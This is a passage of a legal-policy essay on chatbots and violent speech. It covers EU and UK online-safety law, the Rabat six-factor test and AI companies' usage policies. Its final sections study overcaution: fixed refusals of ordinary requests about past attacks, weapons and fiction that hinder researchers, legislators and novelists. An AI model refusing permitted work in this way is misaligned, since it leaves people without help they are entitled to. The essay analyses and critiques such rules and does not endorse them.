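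A user can commit the offence by posting the model's answer, but by then the model has already written it. A developer can account for this by asking whether the text would be criminal if the user published it unchanged. Under this test, the model would not write an anonymous post urging readers to burn the Dresden branch, even though the draft is legal while it stays in the chat.

The question works badly for private conversations. If a chatbot spends a month telling a lonely man that the firebombers were right, the public peace is undisturbed until he starts preparing an attack. European law does have offences for private encouragement, as American law has solicitation. German law punishes instigating a crime, and even a failed attempt to instigate a serious one, whether or not it happens in public. The terrorism directive also covers instructing someone in explosives or weapons while knowing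 that they intend to use the skill for terrorism. Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers giving or sending someone a terrorist publication. But all of these offences require a person with some intent, knowledge or recklessness, and there is often no such person behind a chatbot's private answer. A German prosecutor also could not charge the company that runs the chatbot, because German criminal law punishes only people.

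### Removing terrorist content within an hour

Regulators can require a service to control illegal content without proving that anyone at the company committed a crime. But the EU's Regulation 2021/784 on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, does very little to cover the private answers that criminal law misses. It lets a national authority order a hosting service to remove terrorist content across the whole EU within one hour. The definition of terrorist content is wide and includes solicitation, threats, instructions for making weapons for terrorist purposes, and material that glorifies terrorist acts and so causes a danger of more. Material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes is exempt.

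The regulation applies only to services that store information for users and make it available to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. It excludes private messages, so it does not cover a chatbot's answer to one user, though it may cover a conversation that the user makes public through a sharing feature. The one-hour deadline also suits chatbots poorly, because the user would have read a private answer before an authority learned of it, and deleting it would achieve nothing unless the company also stopped the model from writing it again.

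### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services. It requires services to deal with content that is illegal under EU or member state law, but does not itself define violent speech. It imposes heavier duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a chatbot usually does not do. Its definition of a search engine requires only that users can search, in principle, all websites, so a service that answers one person at a time can qualify.

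OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that composes answers should count as a search engine, as one that returns links does. The Commission agreed and designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that this was the first such designation of an AI chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and sets a January 2027 deadline for OpenAI to comply with the additional duties. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and risks to public security, minors and users' mental well-being.

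It is unclear how far this extends beyond search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of search users at 159.1 million and notes that they are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Many answers come from the model without any search. The Commission does not appear to have separated the two functions, although it designated Snapchat's social network and not its messaging service. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission accepts this, the DSA will cover the man who talks to ChatGPT every night about the firebombers even if he never triggers a search.

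Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported the Commission's view that large AI models could also fall under the DSA if a company built them into a service that the Commission had already designated. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is an example.

Even where the DSA applies, its rules on illegal content have the same mismatch as the criminal law. Private praise for a bombing is generally not a crime, so it is hard to classify as illegal content. The duties on public security and mental well-being matter more here, because they cover risks that don't depend on anyone breaking the law. OpenAI might have to consider whether months of sympathetic conversation make some users more dangerous. The DSA would not require it to refuse any particular sentence, though, and it could meet the duty in several ways, such as changing how the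 model responds to repeated talk of violence.

### The British loophole

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 does not cover some of the most private chatbots. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that services covered by the Act must reduce the risk of illegal activity, remove illegal content, and act proactively against "priority offences", which include terrorism offences. These duties have been in force since March 2025. But according to *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from the regulator Ofcom, a chatbot is not subject to the Act if it interacts with only one user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

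A chatbot that searches the web is therefore covered, but a companion that draws only on its own model may not be. Companions seem the greater worry for violence. Sarai, for example, approved of Jaswant Singh Chail's plan in a private conversation. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in 2026 over sexualized images created by Grok, but because of this gap it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

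Ministers acknowledged in March 2026 that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*), and the government proposed a power to change it by regulation. The House of Lords went further that month, voting to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, RPC expected the government to resist because ministers preferred regulation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, contains the government's power. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) says that the new Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots.

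No new duty applies yet. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation that opened on December 8 and runs until January 26, 2027. The government plans to put regulations to Parliament later that year. Providers would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine providers that fail to comply up to £18 million or 10 percent of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

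The Online Safety Act partly settles whose mental state counts when a bot makes content. Under section 192, a service judging whether that content is illegal applies the mental element to the person who may be assumed to control the bot. But the section doesn't establish what that person knew. If a chatbot praises a bombing to one user, the person in control may be a company director who has never heard of the conversation.

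Even if the Act covered every chatbot, section 1 of the Terrorism Act would still apply only to statements made to the public. The existing duties can be extended fairly easily to private conversations about suicide, because encouraging even one person to kill themselves is a crime in England and Wales. They fit private praise for terrorism much less well. The new power described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) offers ministers a way round this, because it also covers the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. A rule based on facilitation could apply when a chatbot drafts a call to violence that the user means to publish, or helps someone prepare an attack, even though only one person reads the answer.

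## International standards: the six-factor Rabat test

European law applies only in Europe, and a company that offers the same chatbot almost everywhere may prefer to follow one standard. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the nearest thing to a worldwide standard. Its Article 19 limits states' power to restrict speech, but Article 20 requires them to prohibit some kinds.

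### What states may and must prohibit

Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three requirements, which lawyers call the three-part test. These requirements resemble the questions the Strasbourg court asks about a conviction.

*Legality* requires a published rule that is clear enough for people to know what they may say and for officials to know what they may restrict. A ban on "unsettling remarks" would be too vague. The restriction must also serve a *legitimate aim*, which can only be protecting other people's rights and reputations, national security, public order, or public health and morals. A government therefore could not restrict speech just to spare a minister embarrassment. *Necessity and proportionality* require that no milder measure would work and that the burden on the speaker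 is not excessive. A lifetime internet ban for one angry post would be excessive even if the rule were clear. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center applies the same three-part test to hateful speech that falls short of incitement.

Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. It is broader than American incitement law because the speaker may be urging discrimination rather than a crime, but narrower because the speech must advocate one of these kinds of hatred. A call to burn down a landlord's house falls outside Article 20 unless it also expresses hatred of the landlord's nationality, race or religion. States can still punish that call as long as they respect Article 19.

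The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation, a statement that excludes or limits part of a treaty. Under it, Article 20 does not authorize or require any American law restricting speech that the US Constitution protects. *Brandenburg* therefore still governs hateful advocacy in the United States.

Article 20 does not explain how to tell when hatred becomes incitement. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, organized four regional workshops on the question in 2011. Experts then met in Morocco in October 2012 and adopted conclusions, which OHCHR published as the *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012). The plan is advisory, but a UN special rapporteur, in a report quoted by the Carter Center, has urged states to adopt its interpretations.

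### The six factors

The plan gives courts six things to consider when they decide whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime:

- *Context* is the social and political situation in which the speaker made and spread the statement.
- *Speaker* refers to the person's position in society, and particularly their standing with the audience.
- *Intent* means that the speaker meant to incite. According to Media Defence's *Module 6*, a training text on hate speech law, merely distributing someone else's statement is not enough. Recklessness isn't enough either.
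- *Content and form* cover how direct and provocative the statement is, as well as its style and the arguments in it.
- *Extent* is how public the statement is, how the speaker spread it and how many people it reached.
- *Likelihood, including imminence*, is the probability that the statement would lead fairly directly to action against the group. Nobody has to have acted on it.

A statement has to satisfy all six factors to be a crime. The Rabat Plan of Action calls for a "high and solid" threshold, with criminal penalties as a last resort, as the Asia Pacific Forum notes. Less serious statements might justify a civil suit, or a public reply and no penalty.

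### How Meta's Oversight Board uses the test

The Oversight Board is the best-documented user of the Rabat test outside government. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Board to review its content decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations. The Board applies human rights law because Meta has committed to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework.

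The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021) concerned two posts that President Donald Trump made on January 6, 2021, while his supporters were rioting at the Capitol. In a video, he repeated his false claim that his opponents had stolen the election and told the rioters to go home in peace. He added, "We love you. You're very special." Less than two hours later he wrote, "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed both posts for praising people engaged in violence. It blocked Trump from posting for 24 hours, then indefinitely.

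The Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* decision (2023) concerned a speech Hun Sen streamed on Facebook in January 2023. He told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat", and spoke of sending gangsters to their homes. About 22 minutes later he said that his party did not encourage people to use force. Meta's experts concluded that the speech broke the company's rule against threats but left it up as newsworthy, partly because the local media had not reported the threats and Cambodians had an interest in hearing them.

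In the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), the speakers were ordinary Facebook users. The riots began in the summer of 2024 after a teenager murdered three girls in Southport and false rumours spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. One post urged people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. Another was a probably AI-generated image of a giant white man chasing smaller Muslim men, with a time and place to gather in Newcastle. The third, also probably AI-generated, showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a toddler past the Houses of Parliament. No human at Meta reviewed any of the posts until the Board took the cases.

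| Factor | Trump | Hun Sen | UK riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A riot in progress after months of false claims about the election | An election six months away and a history of attacks on the opposition | A week of riots aimed at Muslims and immigrants |
| Speaker | The sitting president | Prime minister since 1985, in control of the army, police and courts | Ordinary users, though one image carried an influential account's logo |
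| Intent | Not settled, but he probably knew or should have known the risk | No separate finding under this factor | No separate finding under this factor |
| Content and form | Praise for rioters alongside calls to go home | Threats of beatings and midnight arrests | A call to attack mosques, and two hostile images |
| Extent | At least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram | About 14 million followers and 600,000 views | Roughly 1,000 views or fewer for one post and somewhat more for the others, with potential to spread |
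| Likelihood and imminence | Rioters were inside the Capitol as he posted | Likely and imminent | Significant even for a single post |

The Board upheld Trump's suspension but not its indefinite length, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, which the company later set at two years. In the Cambodian case, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and called for Hun Sen to be suspended for at least six months. Meta refused to suspend him, according to Engadget's *Meta declines Oversight Board recommendation to suspend Cambodia’s former Prime Minister*. In the UK case, Meta had already removed the text post but defended leaving up the two images, and the Board ordered it to remove them.

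The Board did not apply the test quite as the experts wrote it in any of these decisions. A statement has to satisfy all six factors to be a crime, but the Board could not determine what Trump intended and relied on what he should have known, which is close to negligence. The British users were unknown people with small audiences. It was reasonable for the Board to be less strict, since it was deciding whether to delete posts and suspend accounts, not whether to imprison anyone. But if a strong factor can make up for a weak one, the six factors become considerations to weigh rather than a threshold, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

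The Board also uses the test beyond Article 20. Neither Trump's supporters nor Hun Sen was attacking a racial or religious group. In the Trump decision, the Board described the factors as a way to assess the risk of "discrimination, violence, or other lawless action", and the last phrase sounds more like *Brandenburg* than the Covenant. A developer would have to extend the test in the same way, because a rule limited to Article 20 would allow a post sending a mob to a mayor's house.

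The Board applied the imminence factor especially flexibly. The Capitol rioters were already inside the building, while the gathering in Newcastle was six days away and Cambodia's election was six months away. Meta had argued that Hun Sen's threats were not specific and had no connection to ongoing violence. The Board replied that he had named at least one opponent, and that any call for violence was credible from a man with his record and his control over the police. It also cited Human Rights Watch, which linked later attacks on opposition members directly to the speech. This is strong evidence that violence was likely but weaker evidence that it was imminent, because people who might be attacked at any time over the next six months face a continuing danger rather than an immediate one.

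The Board's reasoning is least convincing on the image of the toddler. The Board stated that each British post "directly calls for or encourages violence", but that image contains no instruction to do anything. The Board also relied on Meta's separate rule against portraying a religious group as criminals, which was a better reason to remove the image.

### A chatbot's answer, factor by factor

Suppose that after a stabbing in a town, a user asks a chatbot for a post saying that the local mosque is hiding the attacker and urging everyone to come on Saturday to "shut it down for good". Article 20 covers this kind of speech if the user publishes it, so the Rabat factors should be most useful here.

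The *content and form* factor applies almost fully to AI. The model has the whole text and can judge how directly it urges people to attack the mosque, though the model can still misread the language. In the Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026), Meta had removed an Urdu post about corrupt officials, which its own translation rendered as a prayer for God to "drown those bastards". A later translation had "damn" instead of "drown", and Meta restored the post. A user can also add the dangerous part afterwards. Someone could have asked an image generator for the giant man alone, then added the Newcastle meeting place with another program.

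*Context* carries over in part. A model's training data may cover the history of attacks on mosques, and a model with web access can search for news of the stabbing. But it has no access to the rumour that went round the user's group chat this morning, and it may not have been told which country the user is in. People outside the Oversight Board also lacked context in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a case about an Instagram user who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The digital rights group SMEX (2026) complained that the Board's call for comments left out the country, although context is important under the Rabat Plan. The Board said that it had withheld some details to avoid making the threats and harassment worse. No similar concern keeps such details from a model, and it can often ask the user for them.

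The *intent* factor applies to the user, because a model has no intent that a court would recognize and the developer did not ask for this post. The user might be a rioter, or a mosque trustee who wants a realistic example for training volunteers to report threats. The model has only the user's account to judge by. The Board had months to study Trump's statements and still could not determine his intent.

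*Likelihood* also depends on the user, because the draft cannot bring anyone to the mosque until somebody publishes it. In its reasoning about the riots, the Board found that during severe disorder, even a post by an unknown person could set off more violence. That is another reason for a model to check for rioting before it writes a borderline text.

The *extent* of an answer is one reader unless the user posts it, and then the user controls how far it spreads. The free speech organization ARTICLE 19 lists the public nature of the expression as its own heading under this factor, and a private chat is not public. But only the developer can see how many users receive the same answer. Suppose 40,000 people ask whether Muslims are planning attacks in their towns, and a faulty model answers yes each time. Each answer has one reader, but together the answers reach as many people as a local newspaper.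 A developer should therefore consider how often its model gives an answer, as well as how many people read each one.

The *speaker* factor doesn't fit the model itself, because a chatbot holds no office and has no followers. The Board was concerned that Trump's position might make rioters think they could act with impunity, but nobody would expect such protection because a chatbot approved. If the user publishes the post, the user's own standing matters. A town councillor could do more damage with it than an unknown teenager could, but the model usually can't check which of them is asking. In a private conversation, the chatbot may still have something like standing. A lonely man may trust a companion app more than anybody he knows, which gives the app influence over him. The Board's three decisions offer little help in weighing that influence, because they dealt with leaders and crowds.

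A model that applied the Rabat test as written, and refused only answers that satisfied all six factors, would refuse nothing, because a private answer has neither a public audience nor a speaker with a following. The Board's looser method works better, as long as the model considers content first. The post about the mosque accuses a real congregation and directs a crowd to its building, so the model should refuse to write it for anyone who means to publish it, however few followers they have. Context matters more when the words are ambiguous. The Board accepted that "Enough Is Enough" on its own could be a peaceful slogan about immigration, but rioters had been using it as a hashtag to organize. A model can put the slogan on a rally poster when there is no unrest. In the week of the riots, it should first find out what the rally is for, and refuse if the poster also shows Muslims running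 away.

### One standard for a global company

The main argument for human rights law is that it was written for the whole world. Trump's lawyers asked the Board to "defer to American law". For other leaders, they suggested the law of the leader's own country, with exceptions where the rule of law is weak. The Cambodian case shows how heavily this approach would rely on those exceptions, because Hun Sen controlled the courts that interpreted Cambodian law. A company that followed American law everywhere would avoid this problem, but it would hold most of its users to rules that their own countries never accepted, whereas most countries have accepted the Covenant.

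Proportionality also helps a company choose among the many responses it has that are milder than state punishment. *Brandenburg* doesn't help with that choice, because it is a test of whether a state may punish a speaker. In the 2026 case about the journalist, the Oversight Board agreed that Meta should permanently close the account. But it criticized Meta for having no penalty on Instagram between a ban on live broadcasts and a permanent ban, and suggested suspending a user's ability to post. An AI developer could likewise suspend an account for a month, or have its model write most of a speech but leave out the line about the mosque.

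Human rights law and American law have more in common than this suggests. The Board noted in the Trump case that First Amendment principles also forbid vague restrictions and require restrictions to be narrow. The larger difference is that American law uses a short test with fixed requirements, while the Rabat test balances six factors. The obvious objection to balancing is that nobody can predict the result. Meta told the Board that leaving Hun Sen's speech up was consistent with human rights principles, and the Board used those principles to reach the opposite conclusion. Board members also disagree with each other. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, from September 2026, they divided over a fake video of a Scottish councillor welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women". The majority found that it was hate speech against refugees, while a minority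 thought it was aimed at the councillor's supposed opinions and deserved more protection as political speech.

Some of this follows from the number of factors. Suppose two reviewers agree on any single factor 90 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent. They will agree on all three elements of *Brandenburg* in 73 percent of cases (0.9³) and on all six Rabat factors in 53 percent (0.9⁶). A disagreement about one factor may not change the outcome, but without fixed weights nobody can predict when it will. That is awkward for a test based on human rights law, because Article 19 requires rules clear enough for people to know what they may say.

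A stricter checklist can also fail. Meta found no threat in the image of the giant man because it looked for separate elements, such as a stated target, and the Board thought Meta's reviewers were following their instructions too formulaically. *Brandenburg* is also less predictable in close cases than its three elements suggest. The justices split over what Gregory Hess meant by "later", for example. Much of the test's predictability comes from the fact that it protects almost all speech. An American lawyer could have said with some confidence that Trump's two posts were legal, but Facebook had to decide whether to keep showing them to 35 million people during a riot.

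The objection about predictability is strong for refusals. A model that weighed six factors for every prompt would probably give different answers to users who asked for nearly the same thing, and the users would not know why. The developer can instead weigh the factors when it writes its rules and give the model simpler instructions, such as refusing any text that sends people to attack a real place of worship. If those rules are stricter than the Covenant would allow a state to be, the developer should say so and explain why, as the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression has recommended for companies generally. The full six factors are better suited to decisions about banning a user, because a reviewer has time to find out who the user is and what they did with the text, and the user can appeal.

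## What AI companies' rules take from the law and what they leave out

The large AI companies publish rules on violent content, with many words taken from the law. Anthropic forbids users to *incite* violence and OpenAI forbids *threats*, but neither company defines the term it uses.

### Rules for users and rules for models

Usage policies bind the people who use a model. Some companies also publish a document on how the model itself should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and what Anthropic calls its constitution. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

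Usage policies also affect how developers train models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers filter out training data that would break their policies and train models to refuse forbidden requests. Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model, for example, listed terrorism among the risks this training was supposed to reduce.

| Company | Document and version | Main rules on violence |
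|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies, effective November 20, 2026 | No threats, intimidation or harassment; no terrorism or violence; no weapons development, procurement or use |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, October 29, 2026 | Models must never facilitate severe harms and should account for foreseeable consequences |
| Anthropic | Usage policy, as it stood in late November 2026 | No inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism; no facilitating or promoting any act of violence or intimidation |
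| Anthropic | Constitution, January 2026 | Claude should weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, and must obey a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with weapons of mass destruction |
| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, December 2024 | No content that facilitates violence, incitement to violence or violent extremism |
| Meta | Acceptable use policy for Llama 4, April 2025 | No promoting, inciting or planning violence or terrorism; no content intended to incite bodily harm |

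OpenAI has not changed the wording of its rules for users on threats, violence and weapons since the version of October 29, 2025, despite a year of litigation over the Florida State University shooting. It has instead changed what ChatGPT will answer.

### What happens to each legal element

American law treats speech as incitement only if the speaker intended the crime. Of the four usage policies, only Meta's, which bans content *intended* to incite or promote violence, comes close to requiring this. Anthropic's lists *incite* with *facilitate* and *promote*, and someone can facilitate an attack without knowing it, for instance by having Claude tidy up a floor plan for a friend who secretly plans to attack the building.

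Intent matters more in the documents for models. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should help a user who asks how to whittle a knife but refuse one who asks how to whittle a knife to kill a sister. Claude may stay wary for the rest of the second conversation even if the user claims to have been joking. Unlike that user, the draft protester in *Watts* had a crowd whose laughter supported him. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October Model Spec includes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend.

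The usage policies all apply regardless of how soon violence would follow, so a call to burn down a letting agency next spring breaks them as clearly as a call to do it tonight. Companies use the word *imminent* mainly in deciding whether to alert the authorities. OpenAI uses it for reports to the police, and it appears once in Anthropic's policy, in a promise to report cases where a child may be at "imminent risk" of sexual abuse or exploitation. This division is sensible because a model rarely has information about when a user will publish a text, but urgency is a good reason to call the police.

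Specificity matters a little more. Anthropic bans violence or intimidation "targeting individuals, groups, animals, or property", so there has to be a target. But that list covers almost anything a person could attack, and a user can break the rule without naming the target, a time or a weapon.

The usage policies don't mention likelihood. The constitution addresses it by asking Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and grant others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with it. This applies Learned Hand's formula to a whole population of senders. Newsroom America describes OpenAI's approach as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for "foreseeable consequences", a standard that,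 like the constitution's, is looser than *Brandenburg*'s.

All four companies ban threats or intimidation, but none of their policies depends on whether the recipient would take the words seriously. Read literally, OpenAI's ban covers a birthday card that jokingly threatens to murder a brother if he eats the last slice of cake. The companies' bans on harassment also cover much of what threat law would miss in a case like Jane Doe's.

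Anthropic comes closest to European law on glorification. Its users may not "promote, trivialize, or glorify graphic violence" or celebrate the suffering of individuals. But "graphic" refers to gore, while European legislators worry about praise that makes another attack more likely. A slapstick sketch in which a knight loses both arms trivializes graphic violence and endangers nobody. A dignified poem honouring last month's assassin could be much more dangerous even though it contains no gore, but it might break Anthropic's separate rule against promoting extremism. Britain's Terrorism Act distinguishes the sketch from the poem much better, because its test is whether readers would infer that they should imitate the killer now. OpenAI's policy does not mention glorifying violence.

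Anthropic also forbids "material support" for organizations or individuals associated with violent extremism. The phrase comes from American terrorism law, which makes it a crime to help foreign groups on an official list. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld that law even against people who wanted to teach listed groups how to settle disputes peacefully. Anthropic's rule doesn't refer to a list, so someone at the company has to decide which organizations count.

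### Exceptions for fiction and news

Google's policy has the broadest written exception. The company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Germany's law on instructions for violent crime and the EU regulation on terrorist content contain similar exemptions.

Anthropic's policy protects "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but only in the rule against impersonating people. It mentions journalism in the section on surveillance. The section on violence has neither exception. OpenAI's usage policies have no exception for fiction or news, though the company may allow particular partners otherwise prohibited uses. The policies also forbid using its services for violent role-play by minors.

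ChatGPT and Claude can still write thrillers. A scene in which one character shoots another hardly facilitates violence, and OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to consider context. But a novelist who loses an account over a chapter about a massacre would have nothing in the company's policy to cite in an appeal. The companies could easily fix this by adding a sentence that exempts fiction that gives no practical help with an attack.

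### Instructions, and the difference between *and* and *or*

Companies' rules differ most from the law on instructions. *Rice*, the *Hit Man* case, depended on the publisher's intent to help murderers. A company can and should refuse to give a bomb recipe even to a user with innocent intentions. But read literally, OpenAI's ban on weapons "use, including conventional weapons", would also cover a deer hunter who asks how to adjust a rifle sight. Anthropic's longer and more precise section on weapons covers designing, making and modifying them but restricts acquiring them only when that is illegal, so a user could ask Claude where to buy a hunting rifle lawfully.

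Anthropic's wording used to be broader in one respect. An archived, undated version of its policy forbade users to "describe, encourage, support, or provide instructions on how to commit violent acts". The current section on violence omits *describe*, a word that could have applied to a crime reporter.

The way company rules combine their elements also makes them stricter than the law. *Brandenburg* requires every element, so a prosecutor who proves direction and imminence but not likelihood loses the case. Company rules require only one. A user breaks Anthropic's rule by inciting, facilitating or promoting extremism, so each verb added to the rule makes it broader.

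Examples could show where the limits are, but published ones tend to be easy. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show the model or the reader what to do in a difficult case. Judges can't avoid difficult cases, because people usually litigate close questions.

### OpenAI's limits of October 2026

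In April 2026 OpenAI noted that people talk about violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous", and said it trained ChatGPT to tell these apart. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* similarly explains that more capable models need to "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions do not cover.

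The next day OpenAI published "Community safety report and new protections for teens", which left less to judgment. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and attackers. It would decline to piece together the course of an attack or to explain what weapons the attacker had and where they came from, and it would avoid comparing in detail the harm done by different attacks. OpenAI wrote that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", even if the same information is elsewhere online. Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

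The post also included a rule that does depend on context. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI did not define those signs and wrote that it was still working out how to recognize them reliably. It expected to begin introducing the safeguards within a few weeks.

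For questions about past attacks, OpenAI has replaced a judgment about the user with a fixed rule about the subject. Under the April approach, a criminologist and a would-be imitator could get different answers to the same question if something in their conversations set them apart, but the October rule gives both the same reduced answer. This has advantages. The rule treats no user as a suspect, users can't get round it by claiming to be novelists, and the company can test it without guessing at anyone's motives.

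The restrictions hinder people with good reasons to ask. A legislator considering a gun storage law may want to know how the last twenty school shooters got their weapons. A researcher studying magazine limits needs to compare how much harm shooters did with different guns. OpenAI is restricting almost exactly these details, which are central to the political debate about preventing the next attack.

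An example with invented figures shows the tradeoff between the two approaches. Suppose 200,000 people a month ask ChatGPT to reconstruct a past shooting, and 20 of them are planning a new one. The company's system for detecting warning signs identifies 70 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

- If ChatGPT withholds details only from users whom the system flags, it withholds them from 14 planners and about 2,000 other people. The remaining 6 planners get the details.
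- If it withholds details from everyone, all 20 planners go without, and so do 199,980 other people.

The fixed rule stops 6 more planners but restricts roughly 198,000 more answers, or about 33,000 for each additional planner stopped. That would be justified if the details often made the difference between an attack and no attack, but not if the planners can find them in a news archive in ten minutes, as OpenAI's own wording suggests they sometimes can. A better detector would weaken the case for the fixed rule, but OpenAI has not published error rates for its current detector.

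The Florida State University shooting may help explain the choice. ChatGPT allegedly told Phoenix Ikner how many victims it takes for an attack to make national news. A limit on comparing the harm done in past attacks would probably have covered part of that answer, even if no system had flagged him.

### Narrower answers for teenagers

*OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that OpenAI already limited help that could lead teenagers to weapons before the October changes. Those changes also restrict practical information about weapons and security systems. *OpenAI Adds Stricter Limits For Teens Asking About Firearms* (Chen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the limits apply even if a question "appears harmless". Teenagers can still ask for help preventing or de-escalating violence.

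This rule depends on who is asking, but only on their age. It applies equally to a seventeen-year-old who competes in biathlon and one who has been threatening classmates. OpenAI predicts age from how people use ChatGPT, and adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI gave no figures on how often it misclassifies people.

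The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a state law against telling teenagers how a rifle works would face similar objections. Private companies face no such limit on their own rules, though they do face critics. On October 7, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" after testing more than 4,000 prompts. The findings that EconoTimes reports concern alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, not weapons. OpenAI disputed them.

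Age limits also reduce privacy, because a company can't apply them without learning something about every user's age. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* warns that others have used child safety as a "cudgel" to weaken privacy protections. The age limit on practical weapons information still seems easier to defend than the limit on past attacks, since most teenagers who need the information for sport or hunting can ask an adult responsible for the gun.

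### Why a company can be stricter than a court

A refusal is far less serious for a user than a prison sentence, so an AI company doesn't need to guard against wrong decisions as strictly as a court does. The company also has to decide before any harm happens.

Courts also use the legal tests to decide what speech a society must tolerate, whereas a developer has to decide what its model should help users do. A ghostwriter who thinks Clarence Brandenburg had a right to give his speech can still decline to improve it, and nobody would call that censorship. This seems the most persuasive of the arguments, at least when the user wants the model to compose something. It is weaker when the user wants facts, because a librarian who won't say what weapons were used at Columbine is withholding information, not declining to join a cause.

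### The price of strict private rules

The comparison with a ghostwriter depends on there being many ghostwriters, but only a few companies run the leading chatbots. A rule at one of them can immediately affect hundreds of millions of people. If the three largest adopted the same limit on details of past attacks, many users would never see those details. People can, however, run models such as Meta's Llama on their own computers, where no company monitors each conversation. That makes the strict rules less oppressive but also less effective, because a determined attacker has more reason than a curious student to set up such a model.

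In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that it values autonomy and intellectual freedom. It did not want to train models to obey only the instructions it judged socially beneficial, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October limit is much narrower than such a policy, but a rule that disregards the user's reasons is hard to reconcile with those values.

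Strict company rules are more worrying when the government pushes for them. A law that forbade detailed accounts of past massacres would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, but a state can come close to the same result by suing or investigating a company until it adopts such a rule itself. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Coercion is hard to prove, however. OpenAI tightened its rules while Florida was suing it, but several victims were suing too, and its staff may have acted because they were horrified by what they read in the logs.

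Users have few ways to challenge such a rule. They can appeal the closure of an account to OpenAI, but no court reviews whether a restriction on answers was necessary. The EU's Digital Services Act may give users slightly more protection, because it requires online services to have due regard to fundamental rights when they enforce their terms against content that users provide. It is unclear whether this covers a model's refusal to write something.

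Fixed rules hurt researchers and writers most. Anthropic already offers a partial remedy for other subjects by letting people who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A company could do the same for criminologists, threat-assessment teams and journalists who study mass attacks. This would help a university department more than an unpublished novelist, who has no credentials to show. For the novelist, it would be better to let ChatGPT describe an invented attack in the detail a story needs, without reproducing the preparations for a real one.

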